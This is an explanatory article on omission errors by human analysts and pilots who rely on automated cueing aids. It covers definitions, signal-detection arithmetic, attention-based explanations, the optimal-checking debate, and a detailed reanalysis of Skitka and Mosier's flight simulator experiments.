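# Omission errors when human analysts rely on automated cueing

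## What an omission error is

An omission error is a person's failure to notice or respond to an event because an automated aid did not flag it. An aid is any system that detects or flags events for a person who remains responsible for finding them, such as a cockpit warning panel or software that marks suspicious patches on a medical scan.

Suppose a naval analyst is searching a sonar scan, a long image of the sea floor made from sound echoes. A detection program has circled objects that may be mines. The analyst scrolls through the image, stopping at each circle to accept or reject it. The program has missed a mine between two of the circles. The mine appears on the screen, but the analyst scrolls past without reporting it.

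The scene is close to real practice. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, analysed how thirty-six active-duty service members trained in this job searched simulated scans with similar circles. The researchers modelled the aid on systems already in use, so it circled some harmless objects and left some real targets uncircled. Each circle is a cue, which is a mark, box, arrow or message that an aid uses to point a person to a possible target. The mine between the circles is an uncued target.

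### Omission, commission and their neighbours

Much of the vocabulary comes from work by the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier with NASA in the 1990s, as airliners became more automated. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on one stage of that work, describes omission errors as cases in which people "fail to notice a problem because an automated aid fails to detect it". In a commission error, people "follow an automated directive or warning, at the expense of verifying it", or follow it although other evidence contradicts it. An analyst who accepts an aid's circle around a rock makes a commission error. Skitka and Mosier grouped both errors under automation bias, the use of an aid's output in place of one's own search and checking.

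Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) use "omission" differently. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes it as a failure to act on an accurate signal, so an analyst who dismisses a correct circle makes an omission error. On Skitka's usage, that analyst has failed to use a correct cue, and an omission error means missing a mine that the aid did not circle. The distinction matters because an analyst who dismisses correct circles should trust the aid more, while one who misses uncircled mines should rely less on the absence of a circle.

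Complacency means checking an automated system less often than the task requires, whether or not an error follows. Merritt and colleagues find that most definitions share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some standard requires, and performs poorly as a result. The third element is open to dispute, because if complacency exists only where something has gone wrong, it cannot explain why things go wrong. Merritt and colleagues report that some researchers prefer to compare a person's checking rate with an optimal rate. This avoids the circularity, but someone has to work out the optimal rate, which depends on how often the aid fails and what else the person has to do.

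Reliance and compliance are narrower terms. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguished them as two forms of response to a warning system. In *On the relation between reliance and compliance in an aided visual scanning task*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) use compliance for the tendency to do what an alert calls for and reliance for the tendency not to act while there is no alert. For the sonar analyst, compliance means acting as if a mine is there when a circle appears, and reliance means acting as if nothing is there when no circle does. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* argues for these terms because an observer can record both directly, whereas automation bias and complacency are hard to measure objectively and require inferences about a person's state of mind.

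One missed mine can fall under several of these terms. The analyst who scrolled past it relied on the aid, taking no action where the aid drew no circle. If the analyst also looked at the unmarked stretches less than the job required, that was complacency, and if the analyst treated the missing circle as a substitute for searching, that was automation bias. In other cases, only some of the terms apply. An analyst may rely on the aid all day and make no error because the unmarked stretches happen to be empty. Another may look straight at the uncircled mine and decide that it is a rock, partly because the aid did not mark it. This is still an omission error, but it is not complacency, because the analyst did check.

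### Hits, false alarms and rare targets

Whether it is sensible to rely on the aid depends on how often a target is present when the aid gives no cue. A few terms from signal detection theory (the statistics of telling signals from noise) let us state this precisely. In this invented example, an aid has screened 1,000 sonar images, 20 of which contain a mine.

| | Image contains a mine | Image contains no mine | Total |
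|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gives a cue | 16 (hits) | 98 (false alarms) | 114 |
| Aid gives no cue | 4 (misses) | 882 (correct rejections) | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of real targets that a person or machine detects, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that a person or machine wrongly reports as targets, here 98 of 980, or 10%. Prevalence is the share of images or moments that contain a target, here 2%.

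Both rates depend on a threshold, the strength of evidence at which a person or machine reports a target. Suppose an engineer lowers the aid's threshold until it cues 18 of the 20 mines, which raises the false-alarm rate to 30%. Only two mines now lack a cue, but the analyst has 312 cues to check instead of 114. Lowering the threshold increases both hits and false alarms, and the added false alarms can undo the benefit of the added hits. Smith and colleagues warn that checking many false cues can lead operators to distrust the aid and ignore it.

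When mines are rare, the lack of a cue seems very reliable. In the table, an analyst who opens the 886 uncued images will find a mine in about one of every 220. If the same 20 mines were spread over 10,000 images, the same aid would still miss four, but they would lie among some 9,000 uncued images, about one in 2,250. The analyst would have about a tenth as much reason to check those images, although the aid had not improved. Threats can be even rarer in real searches. Smith and colleagues note that operators often inspect entire datasets without encountering one. Test collections tend to contain a much higher proportion of mines. R&D World's *Computer scientists speed up mine detection* describes a set of 450 sonar images with 150 inert mines, one for every three images.

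In the table, the positive predictive value, or the share of cues that are right, is 16 of 114 (14%). The negative predictive value, or the share of silences that are right, is 882 of 886 (more than 99%). Compliance ought to follow the positive value and reliance the negative one. But when Wiczorek and colleagues varied both in a visual scanning task, compliance held fairly steady as the negative value changed, while reliance shifted with both values. So how often an aid's alerts are correct affects how people behave when it gives none.

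False-alarm rates from search tasks need careful interpretation because nobody can count the places on a sea floor where there is nothing. Smith and colleagues recorded a correct rejection when a participant correctly labelled an object of another target type or dismissed a wrong circle. They did not count rocks that participants passed without comment. Their false-alarm rates of around 80%, with and without the aid, therefore do not mean that participants reported 80% of the harmless objects in the scan.

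### What reaches the analyst

An aid can only lead a person to overlook something the person had a chance to see. Whether they had that chance depends on how the system delivers the data.

In a marked feed, the analyst can see all the data, with the aid's cues laid over it. The sonar scan with its dashed circles is an example. Participants in the study by Smith and colleagues could scroll through the whole scan, zoom in, adjust the contrast and report objects that had no circle, and they had up to three hours for each session. Because the analyst can catch targets that the aid misses, the useful measure is the catch rate on uncued targets, which is the share of those targets that the analyst finds.

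The same feed works differently for an analyst who is short of time. At half a minute per image, an analyst with two hours can view 240 of the 1,000 images in the table. After the 114 with cues, there is time for 126 of the other 886, about one in seven. All the images are available, but even a perfect observer who picked those 126 at random would probably open none of the four with an uncued mine. The analyst can still catch the machine's misses, but the workload limits how many.

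In a filtered feed, the analyst receives only the data that the machine has flagged. The analyst never sees the four mines, so the catch rate on uncued targets is zero regardless of skill or diligence. Skitka's wording could be stretched to cover this case, since a person does fail to notice a problem because an aid failed to detect it. But reliance and complacency can't explain the miss, because they describe what people do with information they could have consulted, and the analyst had no access to the unflagged data. Better training cannot recover the targets, so the remedy has to be a change to the machine's threshold, a second sensor, or a decision to let some unflagged data through.

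Marked and filtered feeds can look alike to the analyst, who mostly judges flagged items in both. A designer can also turn a marked feed into a filtered one with a small software change, such as a default view that hides unflagged images. If the analyst can switch that view off but never has time to, the feed is effectively filtered even though the unflagged images are still available.

### The with-and-without-aid test

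An analyst who misses an uncued mine has not necessarily made an omission error. People also miss mines when they work without an aid, because sonar images are noisy, mines can lie half buried, and attention fades. A miss is an omission error only if it would not have happened without the aid. The test is whether people miss the same event more often with the aid than without it.

The catch rate on uncued targets isn't enough by itself to measure the effect of missing cues, because the targets an aid misses may well be the faint or odd ones that people also find hard. If analysts find 95% of cued mines and 40% of uncued ones, part of the gap may come from the missing cues and part from the uncued mines being harder to find. Separating the two effects requires a comparison on identical targets.

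A study that reports only overall hit rates can also hide omission errors. In the 20-mine example, an analyst without the aid might find 14 of the 16 easier mines and 2 of the 4 that the aid would miss. With the aid, the analyst might find all 16 cued mines but only 1 of the 4 uncued ones. The aid helps overall, raising the hit rate from 80% to 85%, but the hit rate on uncued mines falls from 50% to 25%. Of the three mines still missed, two would have been missed without the aid too, and one is missed because of it.

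Equal totals are just as ambiguous. Smith and colleagues found nearly the same overall hit rate with and without the circles. Those rates pool circled and uncircled targets, and they also count a miss whenever a participant rejected a correct circle. The rates could be similar because the circles had no effect, or because a gain on circled targets offset a loss on uncircled ones.

Skitka had 80 undergraduates fly a simplified flight simulation, half with a monitoring aid that prompted them about events and half without one. Both groups had the same gauges and map on the screen, and the students with the aid knew that it was fallible and that the instruments were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and Skitka compared how many of those six each group missed. Any response, even a wrong one, counted as noticing the event. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44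 of the six and students without it missed 0.18. About 0.18 of the 2.44 misses would therefore have happened without the aid, and the remaining 2.26 are omission errors.

The test gives a difference between rates, so it cannot show which of a student's misses the aid caused. Skitka points out that no equivalent test exists for commission errors, because people cannot follow a wrong directive from an aid they do not have.

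Many experiments make a weaker comparison. In *The message matters*, participants searched images for cancers while a computer message recommended either "Recall" or "No Recall", and they missed more cancers under "No Recall". Comparing the two messages gives good evidence that they influenced participants, but it does not show how many of those cancers the same people would have missed with no message. An explicit "No Recall" may also influence people more than the absence of a circle.

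Some kinds of evidence on omission errors come closer to meeting this test than others. In a flight simulator, the experimenter scripts every event and can switch the aid off, so the comparison is clean. But the setting is artificial. Skitka's students, for example, faced 100 events in about 67 minutes. Experiments that vary an aid's reliability or a person's workload can show when the extra misses increase and when they disappear. Studies of target cueing in imagery and sonar are closer to an analyst's job, but they provide evidence on omission errors only if they report results for uncued targets separately and include an unaided condition for comparison.

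Accident investigations and service records deal with trained people and real consequences. An investigator can often establish that a warning system gave no alert and that the crew did nothing, but can only judge what the crew would have done without the system. Trials of remedies can also provide evidence about causes. If a change to training or to a display raises the share of uncued targets that people catch, while the targets stay the same, then at least some of the earlier misses were avoidable.

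## Why people miss what an aid does not flag

When an analyst makes an omission error, the aid has changed either how the analyst searches or how the analyst judges what is on the screen. Psychologists have proposed several explanations for this change, and two or three may apply to the same person in the same session. But they make different predictions about which images will produce more misses and where the analyst will be looking when a miss occurs, so experiments can distinguish many of them.

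### Five explanations

The simplest explanation is that analysts check the aid's output instead of searching the scan themselves. Examining a sonar scan is slow and tiring, but seeing whether the aid has circled anything takes only a glance, so analysts treat an unmarked stretch as clear. Skitka and Mosier included this idea in their definition of automation bias. If it is right, analysts using the aid should miss more mines than unaided analysts, even in scans with no circles. Analysts who overlook uncued mines should also tend to accept circles around rocks, since both errors come from relying on the aid's output and neglecting the sea floor.

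Circles also draw the eye. An analyst who intends to search the whole scan may still spend most of the time in and around the circles, as experimenters have reported in searches of terrain for cued military targets. If this explains the misses, an uncued mine should be harder to find when a circle is on the same screen, and analysts are likely to search scans without circles as they normally would.

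Alternatively, the analyst may search well but stop too soon. After judging the last circle, the analyst feels that the scan is finished and moves on. Radiologists see a form of this even without an automated aid, which they call satisfaction of search. A reader who has found one abnormality on an X-ray is more likely to overlook another. If this explanation is right, analysts should stop viewing soon after they judge the last circle, and they should be much more likely to find an unmarked mine that they pass on the way to that circle than one beyond it.

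Another explanation comes from research on groups, where people often put less effort into a shared job because each expects someone else to catch what they miss. An analyst may treat the aid as that other person. In flight simulator experiments, handing over responsibility in this way correlated with missing events. If the handover causes the misses, telling analysts that they will be held personally accountable for every uncued mine should reduce the misses without changing the display.

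In all four of these accounts, the analyst could miss the mine by not looking at it. People can also look straight at something and not take it in. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews research on mind wandering, in which thoughts drift away from the task. In the studies it covers, people spent between 24% and 60% of their time mind wandering. During these episodes, people detect fewer signals and react more slowly. Brain recordings also show stronger alpha waves over the back of the head, which researchers interpret as a sign that the brain is damping down sensory input.

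Mind wandering explains omission errors only if an aid makes it more common. In an experiment that Gouraud and colleagues describe, Casner and Schooler had pilots fly the approach to landing in a simulator and asked them at set moments what they were thinking about. At higher levels of automation, when the pilots did not have to interact with the system, their thoughts strayed more often to unrelated matters, although they could have used the free time to plan the rest of the flight. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that operators check a reliable system less, and that the attention this frees goes to unrelated thoughts. They add that mind wandering might instead come first and lead operators to check less, and that the data do not yet show which is the case.

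Scans without circles separate some of these explanations. If analysts missed mines only because circles drew their attention or because they stopped searching early, they would do as well on these scans as they do with no aid. If they miss more, that suggests they are relying on the aid's output instead of searching, handing over responsibility to it, or letting their thoughts wander. Eye tracking can then help separate these remaining explanations, because only analysts who look without taking things in should regularly miss mines they have looked at directly.

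The eye-tracking evidence mostly supports the explanation that people miss an automated system's errors because they look at it less. Merritt and colleagues cite several studies in which people who missed such errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the system's work. Two other research teams moved that part to the centre of the screen, where people could hardly avoid seeing it, but this did not solve the problem. Merritt and colleagues conclude that where people look is not the whole explanation, and that people shift attention away from the automated task and towards the tasks they do by hand.

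### The attention model of Parasuraman and Manzey

Attention is also the common element in the best-known attempt to combine these explanations. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and argued that complacency and automation bias are different manifestations of overlapping processes. Their model starts with a person's general tendency to leave an aid unchecked and ends with an observable error.

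1. The person has some readiness to check this particular aid less than the task requires, which Parasuraman and Manzey call complacency potential. It depends on the aid, including how reliable and consistent it has been, and on the person, including attitudes to technology and confidence in working without help.
2. Circumstances decide whether the readiness has any effect. An analyst with one scan to search and all day to do it may check everything despite great faith in the aid. With a radio to answer and a second screen to watch, the same analyst has to take attention from somewhere.
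3. Attention moves away from the raw data. The analyst either looks at the unmarked stretches less often or looks at them with less thought.
4. The analyst's picture of the situation comes to depend on the aid. While the aid is right, that picture is accurate and nobody can see from the results that anything has changed.
5. The aid makes a mistake, and the analyst makes an omission or commission error.

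The results of checking less affect how much an analyst checks later. When nothing goes wrong, the analyst becomes more willing to check less, much as a driver who has never met a train at a level crossing gradually stops slowing down. An analyst who notices a failure trusts the aid less and starts checking more again.

The two loops are unequal because analysts can respond only to failures they notice. When an analyst scrolls past an uncued mine, it looks the same to them as correctly unmarked sea floor. An experiment at the US Naval Research Laboratory gives some support for this. *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) had 73 people monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm. Trust rose among participants who did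 not detect the failures and fell among those who did. However, the experiment lasted less than an hour, and the rise in trust does not show that those people went on to check less. The researchers also did not report an unaided group, so the 66% who overlooked the miss cannot all be counted as having made omission errors.

The same pattern may arise without trust or attitudes playing any part. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) simulates an operator with a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections. The simulated operator reproduced the basic complacency effect, along with the effects of variable reliability, task complexity, and handing control back to the operator from time to time. This does not prove that people work the same way, but it does mean that an experiment showing these effects cannot, on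 its own, establish that overconfidence causes them.

### When it makes sense to search less

Merritt and colleagues note that Parasuraman and Manzey themselves allowed that moving attention away from a highly reliable aid may be rational, so checking less may not be a lapse. Some arithmetic shows the extent to which this is true.

Suppose an aid with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate screens 10,000 images, 200 of which contain a target.

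| | Holds a target | Holds no target | Total | Share holding a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 | 27% |
| Unflagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 | 0.2% |
| All images | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 | 2% |

Before the aid runs, an image has a 2% chance of holding a target. If the aid leaves it unflagged, the chance falls to 20 in 9,330, or about 0.2%. Bayes' rule gives the same result. The aid leaves unflagged 10% of images with a target and 95% of images without one, so the lack of a flag multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 49 by 0.10/0.95, or roughly one ninth.

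Suppose the analyst spends half a minute on each image, has an 80% chance of finding any target in an image they open, and has other useful work to do. Searching all the images without the aid, the analyst finds a target about every 31 minutes. Searching only the flagged images, they find one about every two minutes, while searching only the unflagged images takes nearly five hours per target found.

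Whether the analyst should search the unflagged images therefore depends on how much a found target is worth. If it is worth ten hours of the analyst's time, the unflagged images deserve a full search. If it is worth two hours, it is sensible to search every image when there is no aid and to skip the unflagged ones when there is. With the aid, the analyst then misses all 20 unflagged targets, about 16 of which they would have found without it. Under the with-and-without-aid test, those misses count as omission errors, even though skipping the images was a sound decision.

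This defence is weaker in the many military and medical searches where missing a target is far worse than losing five hours of someone's time. The arithmetic also applies only to images with no flag. A flag on one object is no reason to think the rest of the image is empty, and because navies often lay mines in groups, it may be a reason to search the surroundings harder. The numbers above therefore don't justify fixating on the flagged object or stopping after judging it.

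The analyst also has to know that the hit rate is 90%, and can learn this only very slowly from experience. If the hit rate slips to 70%, because the sea floor is different or the enemy has changed its mines, the unflagged images contain 60 targets instead of 20. An analyst who checks 100 of them, and would spot any target there, still finds nothing 53% of the time, compared with 81% at the original hit rate. Finding nothing in 100 images is thus only weak evidence that the aid is still good, but in Parasuraman and Manzey's model, this kind of fault-free experience leads people to check less.

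### The optimal-checking objection

If a faultless analyst can make 16 omission errors, the errors alone cannot show that an analyst is complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection in 2000, when researchers diagnosed complacency mainly by counting the failures people missed. They argued that nobody can prove complacency without first specifying how often an ideal observer would check. Even that observer will miss some events, because nobody can look everywhere at once. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an aviation industry blog article, quotes their further complaint that the term serves to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the system's design may be at fault.

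Moray later added two terms alongside "complacent", calling operators "sceptical" if they check more often than the ideal observer and "eutectic" if they check equally often.

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson tried to quantify the ideal observer in a chapter of *Human Error, Safety and Systems Development* (2004). Participants in their simplified flight simulation had three equally important tasks: keeping an aircraft inside a rectangle with a joystick, keeping two fuel tanks within limits, and watching four engine gauges. An automated system corrected most faults on the gauges. When it failed to correct one, the participant had ten seconds to step in.

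For each task, Bagheri and Jamieson estimated how performance depends on the number of looks per second. They had people look at one task at a time to the beat of a metronome and recorded the share of failures they missed, or the share of time the aircraft or fuel was out of bounds. This gave each task a cost between 1, for someone who never looks, and 0, for someone who looks constantly. With *x*, *y* and *z* as the rates of looking at the gauges, the aircraft and the fuel, the ideal observer minimises

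C₁(*x*) + C₂(*y*) + C₃(*z*), subject to *x* + *y* + *z* ≤ 1,

where the limit assumes that each look takes one second. The solution was a look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, at the aircraft every 1.5 seconds and at the fuel every 8.5 seconds.

The solution was almost identical whether the automation corrected 87.5% of gauge faults or only 56.25%. Bagheri and Jamieson explain that the remaining failures came at random, so catching a given share of them takes the same rate of looking whether there are two or seven in a ten-minute block. But this depends on their scoring the share of failures missed, which makes missing both of two failures as bad as missing all seven. If each missed failure counted equally, a person with the more reliable system would gain less from each look and could reasonably look less often. The 10,000-image example counts each target separately, which is why a better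 aid justifies less searching there. Neither scoring is wrong in itself, but whether a person who looks less often when the aid is reliable counts as complacent depends on which one is used.

Bagheri and Jamieson then applied their standard to the eye movements of 24 people from one of their earlier experiments. Those with constantly reliable automation caught the fewest failures. They also looked at the gauges less than the other groups did, and less than the ideal observer would, which could suggest complacency. Bagheri and Jamieson nonetheless take the changes over the twelve ten-minute blocks as evidence against complacency, which researchers expect to grow with long exposure to a reliable system. The group's looking first got worse and then improved, and by the eighth block it resembled that of the other groups.

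The group went back to looking at the gauges more often, but its detection rate did not recover. Perhaps these participants were now looking at the gauges without taking in what they showed. Average looking rates can also be misleading, because someone who looks fifteen times in one minute but leaves a gap of twelve seconds can miss a failure that lasts ten seconds. And with two failures per block and 24 people spread over four conditions, the figures could vary a good deal by chance.

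The same data also provide a reply to Moray and Inagaki. If participants with reliable automation had been making a sensible trade by looking at the gauges less, they should have done better at something else, such as controlling the aircraft or the fuel. Bagheri and Jamieson found no significant difference on either task between these participants and others who had identical displays and duties but looked at the gauges more. This comparison supports the claim that the first group checked too little, even without knowing the exact optimal rate of checking, although a small sample could hide a modest benefit.

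The objection also does not affect the with-and-without-aid test, because the aid still causes a rational miss, and that miss matters just as much to the ship. It does change the remedy. Training cannot improve a decision that was already sound given the analyst's situation, so an organisation that wants those targets found has to give the analyst more time, lower the aid's threshold, or make a missed target matter as much to the analyst as it does to the organisation.

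### What a study has to measure

To tell whether a group of analysts is complacent, an experimenter has to measure how often they check, by recording which unflagged images they open and how long they spend on each. When everything is on one screen, this takes an eye tracker, which also shows whether an analyst ever looked at the missed target. Researchers have used eye tracking to study commission errors too. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* describes an experiment in which people guided a convoy with help from a route-planning program. The experimenters tracked eye movements to find out whether people who accepted bad routes had failed to check the information or had checked it and misunderstood it.

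The checking rate means little without a standard to compare it with, and that standard depends on what is lost by missing a target and by spending time looking. The simplest approach is for the experimenter to set both losses, for example by paying participants for each target found and for each minute of other work.

It also helps to ask participants how often they think the aid fails. The Aerossurance article describes a 2012 paper by Gemma Innes-Jones, who proposed replacing "complacency" with a distinction between failing to perceive a risk and perceiving it but accepting it. Two analysts may ignore the same images because one believes the aid never misses and the other knows it does but considers the loss acceptable. Better information about the aid might change the first analyst's behaviour but probably not the second's.

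Omission errors are hard to study when the aid rarely fails. Foroughi and colleagues gave each person a single miss to catch, which is realistic for a very good aid but shows almost nothing about any one person. At half a minute per image, an analyst would need more than 80 hours to go through all 10,000 images and encounter the 20 unflagged targets. Experimenters usually avoid this problem by making the aid fail far more often, but participants who notice the failures have good reason to check more than they would at work.

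## Flight simulator experiments

Airlines and safety agencies automated the cockpit largely to reduce human error, which investigators blamed for many accidents. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) pointed out that cockpit computers now detected and diagnosed malfunctions and recommended or carried out decisions, as well as holding a course. They added that air traffic controllers would soon have software to predict conflicts between aircraft. A pilot who once had to scan the gauges for trouble could now wait for a message about it.

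Mosier worked at NASA's Ames Research Center and Skitka at the University of Illinois at Chicago. Over about four years, their groups studied whether this change removed errors or replaced them with new ones. The Ames group had access to professional pilots and realistic simulators. The Illinois group tested students on a desktop program, which made it easier to run the same events with the aid switched off.

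### Airline pilots and a false fire warning

In an experiment that Mosier, Skitka, Susan Heers and Mark Burdick published in 1998, pilots accustomed to computerised cockpits flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays that closely resembled those of a Boeing 747-400. Both omission and commission errors were possible during the flights.

Aviation Today, a trade publication, described one opportunity for a commission error, a false engine fire alert. Before the flights, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators would help them recognise a real fire. When the crew alerting system announced a fire that the other indicators did not support, virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to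 leave the engine running.

When the pilots explained their decisions, they also tended to remember supporting signs that had not been there. This is a problem for studies of omission errors that rely on interviews. A pilot who recalls a warning light that never came on could also recall checking instruments that went unchecked, so the only dependable record of what someone checked is one made at the time.

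The researchers also tested whether making pilots more accountable would reduce their errors, as it should if pilots miss events because they hand responsibility to the aid. Varying how far the pilots had to answer for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers looked for that pattern only after seeing the data, and it may mean that careful pilots both check more and feel more responsible. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) had already studied accountability as a remedy in two groups of people in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, and their results also concerned participants who felt accountable.

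These flights showed that trained professionals make the errors, but not how many of the errors the automation caused. Measuring that would have required pilots who faced the same events without it. Aviation Today mentions a separate study that came closer to this comparison, in which 75% of crews with auto-sensing equipment shut down an engine, against 25% of pilots with traditional paper checklists. If the shutdown was wrong, it was a commission error, and the study's result doesn't show how crews respond to events that the equipment misses.

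### Did the pilots look and disagree, or not look?

A pilot who obeys a false fire alert may not have checked the other indicators, or may have checked them and believed the alert anyway. If people mostly fail to check, anything that gets them to check should also reduce omission errors.

Skitka tried to separate the two possibilities by giving 70 students a written description of an emergency, with a bang, a smell of smoke and an aircraft that was hard to handle. The computer recommended turning off engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Skitka modelled the dilemma on an incident from a full-flight simulation that Mosier and two other colleagues had run in 1992. Each student made the choice 18 times, while the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varied and the nearest airport was either close or far away.

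Skitka scored a choice as +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students had no overall preference for the computer. When one source was more reliable, the vast majority followed it, whether that was the computer or the gauges, and the distance to the airport made no difference. Individuals leaned one way or the other, and those who leaned towards the computer scored as somewhat more closed-minded on a personality scale (a weak correlation of 0.26).

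Skitka concluded that people in the simulators had acted on the aid's message without checking other sources, rather than checking and discounting them. The written test supports this only indirectly, because it gave students both readings and the odds that each was right, whereas a pilot doesn't know the odds and has little time. It does show that people can weigh an aid's message sensibly once they see the contrary evidence.

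### Eighty students with and without the aid

The experiment with 80 undergraduates, cited earlier as an example of the with-and-without-aid test, provides the comparison missing from the pilot study. Its setup affects how far the result generalizes.

The screen had four parts. In the first, the student used a joystick to keep a circular target centred on a symbol for the aircraft. This task was continuous and demanded the most attention. In the second, a pink square crossed a map, and the student pressed one of two buttons whenever it passed a red or a blue triangle, as a stand-in for radioing the aircraft's position. The third part held four gauges. If one moved into its red zone, the student pressed the button for that gauge, and if three did so together, the student pressed a reset button. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if the student did not respond. The fourth part showed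 messages from the aid announcing each event and recommending what to do. This part stayed unused for half the students.

After two practice runs of five minutes each, every student flew eight trials of 8 minutes and 20 seconds, with 22 events on the map, 22 with three gauges and 56 with a single gauge. The aid handled 88 of these correctly. It gave no message for six, two of each kind, and a wrong directive for another six.

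With about 40 people in each group, the averages given earlier (2.44 misses with the aid and 0.18 without) mean that aided students missed roughly 98 of 240 unannounced events and unaided students missed about seven. The events were not hard to see, since nearly everyone without the aid saw them.

In the report to NASA, Skitka wrote in both the discussion and the abstract that aided students were 65% accurate on the six events. The correct figure is 59%, because they missed an average of 2.44 events. Aviation Today, which summarised the article that the researchers published in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies* in November 1999, gives miss rates of 41% with the aid and 3% without it, which match 2.44 and 0.18 out of six. The 65% probably comes from the other half of the experiment, in which aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and Aviation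 Today reports 65% as the error rate for those directives.

### A better total and more misses

The aided students nonetheless did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 events against 83.68 for the unaided students. Skitka's averages show where the difference came from. The report does not give the figure for unaided students on the wrong-directive events, so it is calculated here by subtraction.

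| What the aid did | Events | Correct with aid | Correct without aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| Gave no message | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
| Gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 | −3.9 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

The aided column adds up to the published total only if the students caught 59% of the unannounced events, which is another reason to discard the 65% figure. The unaided students apparently scored six out of six in the third row. That is plausible because they received no wrong directives, and where the aid would have announced a nonexistent problem, they only had to carry on.

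The aid helped students more than it hurt them because it was right so often. On average, each correctly announced event added about an eighth of a correct response per student, while each unannounced event removed more than a third of one and each wrong directive removed about two thirds. If the aid had given no wrong directives and students had behaved the same on everything else, its advantage would have been nearly nine events instead of five.

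Weighting every event equally suits a simple button-pressing task but not a cockpit. The unannounced events might matter most if an aid fails on unusual emergencies. The unaided students perform better overall if an unannounced event counts for more than about 3.2 routine ones, and most people would give an engine failure or a mine a far higher weight. In a real system, either aided or unaided operators could do better, depending on how many dangerous events the aid catches that a person would have missed.

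The kind of help the aid gave also matters. Unaided students noticed 97% of the six test events but responded correctly to only 82% of the 88 routine ones, partly because any response counted on the test events but only the right one counted on the routine events. If students noticed routine events about as well as the test events, better noticing could have added at most two or three correct responses to the unaided score. The other eight or nine that the aid added must then have come mostly from telling students which button to press, or from getting them to press it in time. An aid that marks objects on a sonar scan doesn't help with the response, so its benefit has to come from detection, where these students had almost nothing to gain.

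Skitka noted that the aided students' score of 88.67 was almost the same as the aid's own reliability of 88%. The breakdown suggests that the match was a coincidence. A student who copied the aid would have scored 88 on the events it announced correctly and zero on the other twelve, whereas the students scored 83 and nearly 6.

### What the students did with the spare attention

Aided students were not measurably better than unaided students at keeping the target centred. An improvement there might have made the aid worth a few misses. Tracking scores varied a great deal between people, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected. The two groups also gave similar ratings of the tasks' difficulty and their own effort.

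As with Bagheri and Jamieson's participants, nothing suggests that the students were making a sensible trade-off. The students may have valued an easier hour for its own sake, but their effort ratings show no sign of that either.

The students also underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events and 94% of its directives were correct, but the aided group estimated afterwards that these figures were about 81% and 82%. Three of the 40 did answer that the aid was perfectly reliable, yet gave figures above zero when asked how often it had failed. Students who believed that the aid missed almost one event in five had good reason to keep watching the gauges. Many missed events anyway, so an inflated idea of the aid's hit rate is unlikely to explain their misses. However, the researchers asked only at the end, so the students may have trusted the aid more during the first few trials.

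Students who felt that the aid made their responses more accurate missed more of the unannounced events, as did those who felt that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. Both correlations were 0.44, so each belief accounts for about a fifth of the variation between students in missed events. The correlations with commission errors were stronger, at 0.59 and 0.66. However, students reported these beliefs after the session, and a student who had relied on the aid throughout might well describe it as having taken over the job. The correlations are consistent with people handing over responsibility and then no longer checking the instruments, but they would look much the same if the students had stopped checking first.

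Skitka's account of a third correlation is confusing. According to the text, students who thought the aid more reliable made fewer errors, which Skitka called "somewhat contradictory". The table, however, shows negative correlations between errors and the share of events on which students thought the aid had failed. Unless the researchers reversed the scale before calculating the correlations, students who noticed or suspected more failures made fewer errors. That contradicts the text, but it is what one would expect of people who keep checking. The effect is small in any case. The correlation between omission errors and the estimated share of unannounced events was −0.32, just short of statistical significance.

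The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events (41%), but the variance in Skitka's statistical test implies a standard deviation of about two events. Some students must therefore have missed one event or none, while others missed most of them, so the average describes few individuals. This spread may matter as much as the average to an organisation choosing who should work with an aid, but six events per person are too few to distinguish reliable watchfulness from luck.

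### Replications and their limits

According to Skitka, the tendency to miss more events with automation than without it has been replicated repeatedly, but most of the replications came from the same two research groups and used the same simulated tasks. In a later experiment on the desktop simulator, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person teams missed unannounced events as often as people working alone did, at an average of 1.85 out of six. That experiment had no unaided group, so it replicated the misses but could not show whether people miss fewer events without automation. The independent Naval Research Laboratory experiment also had no unaided group.

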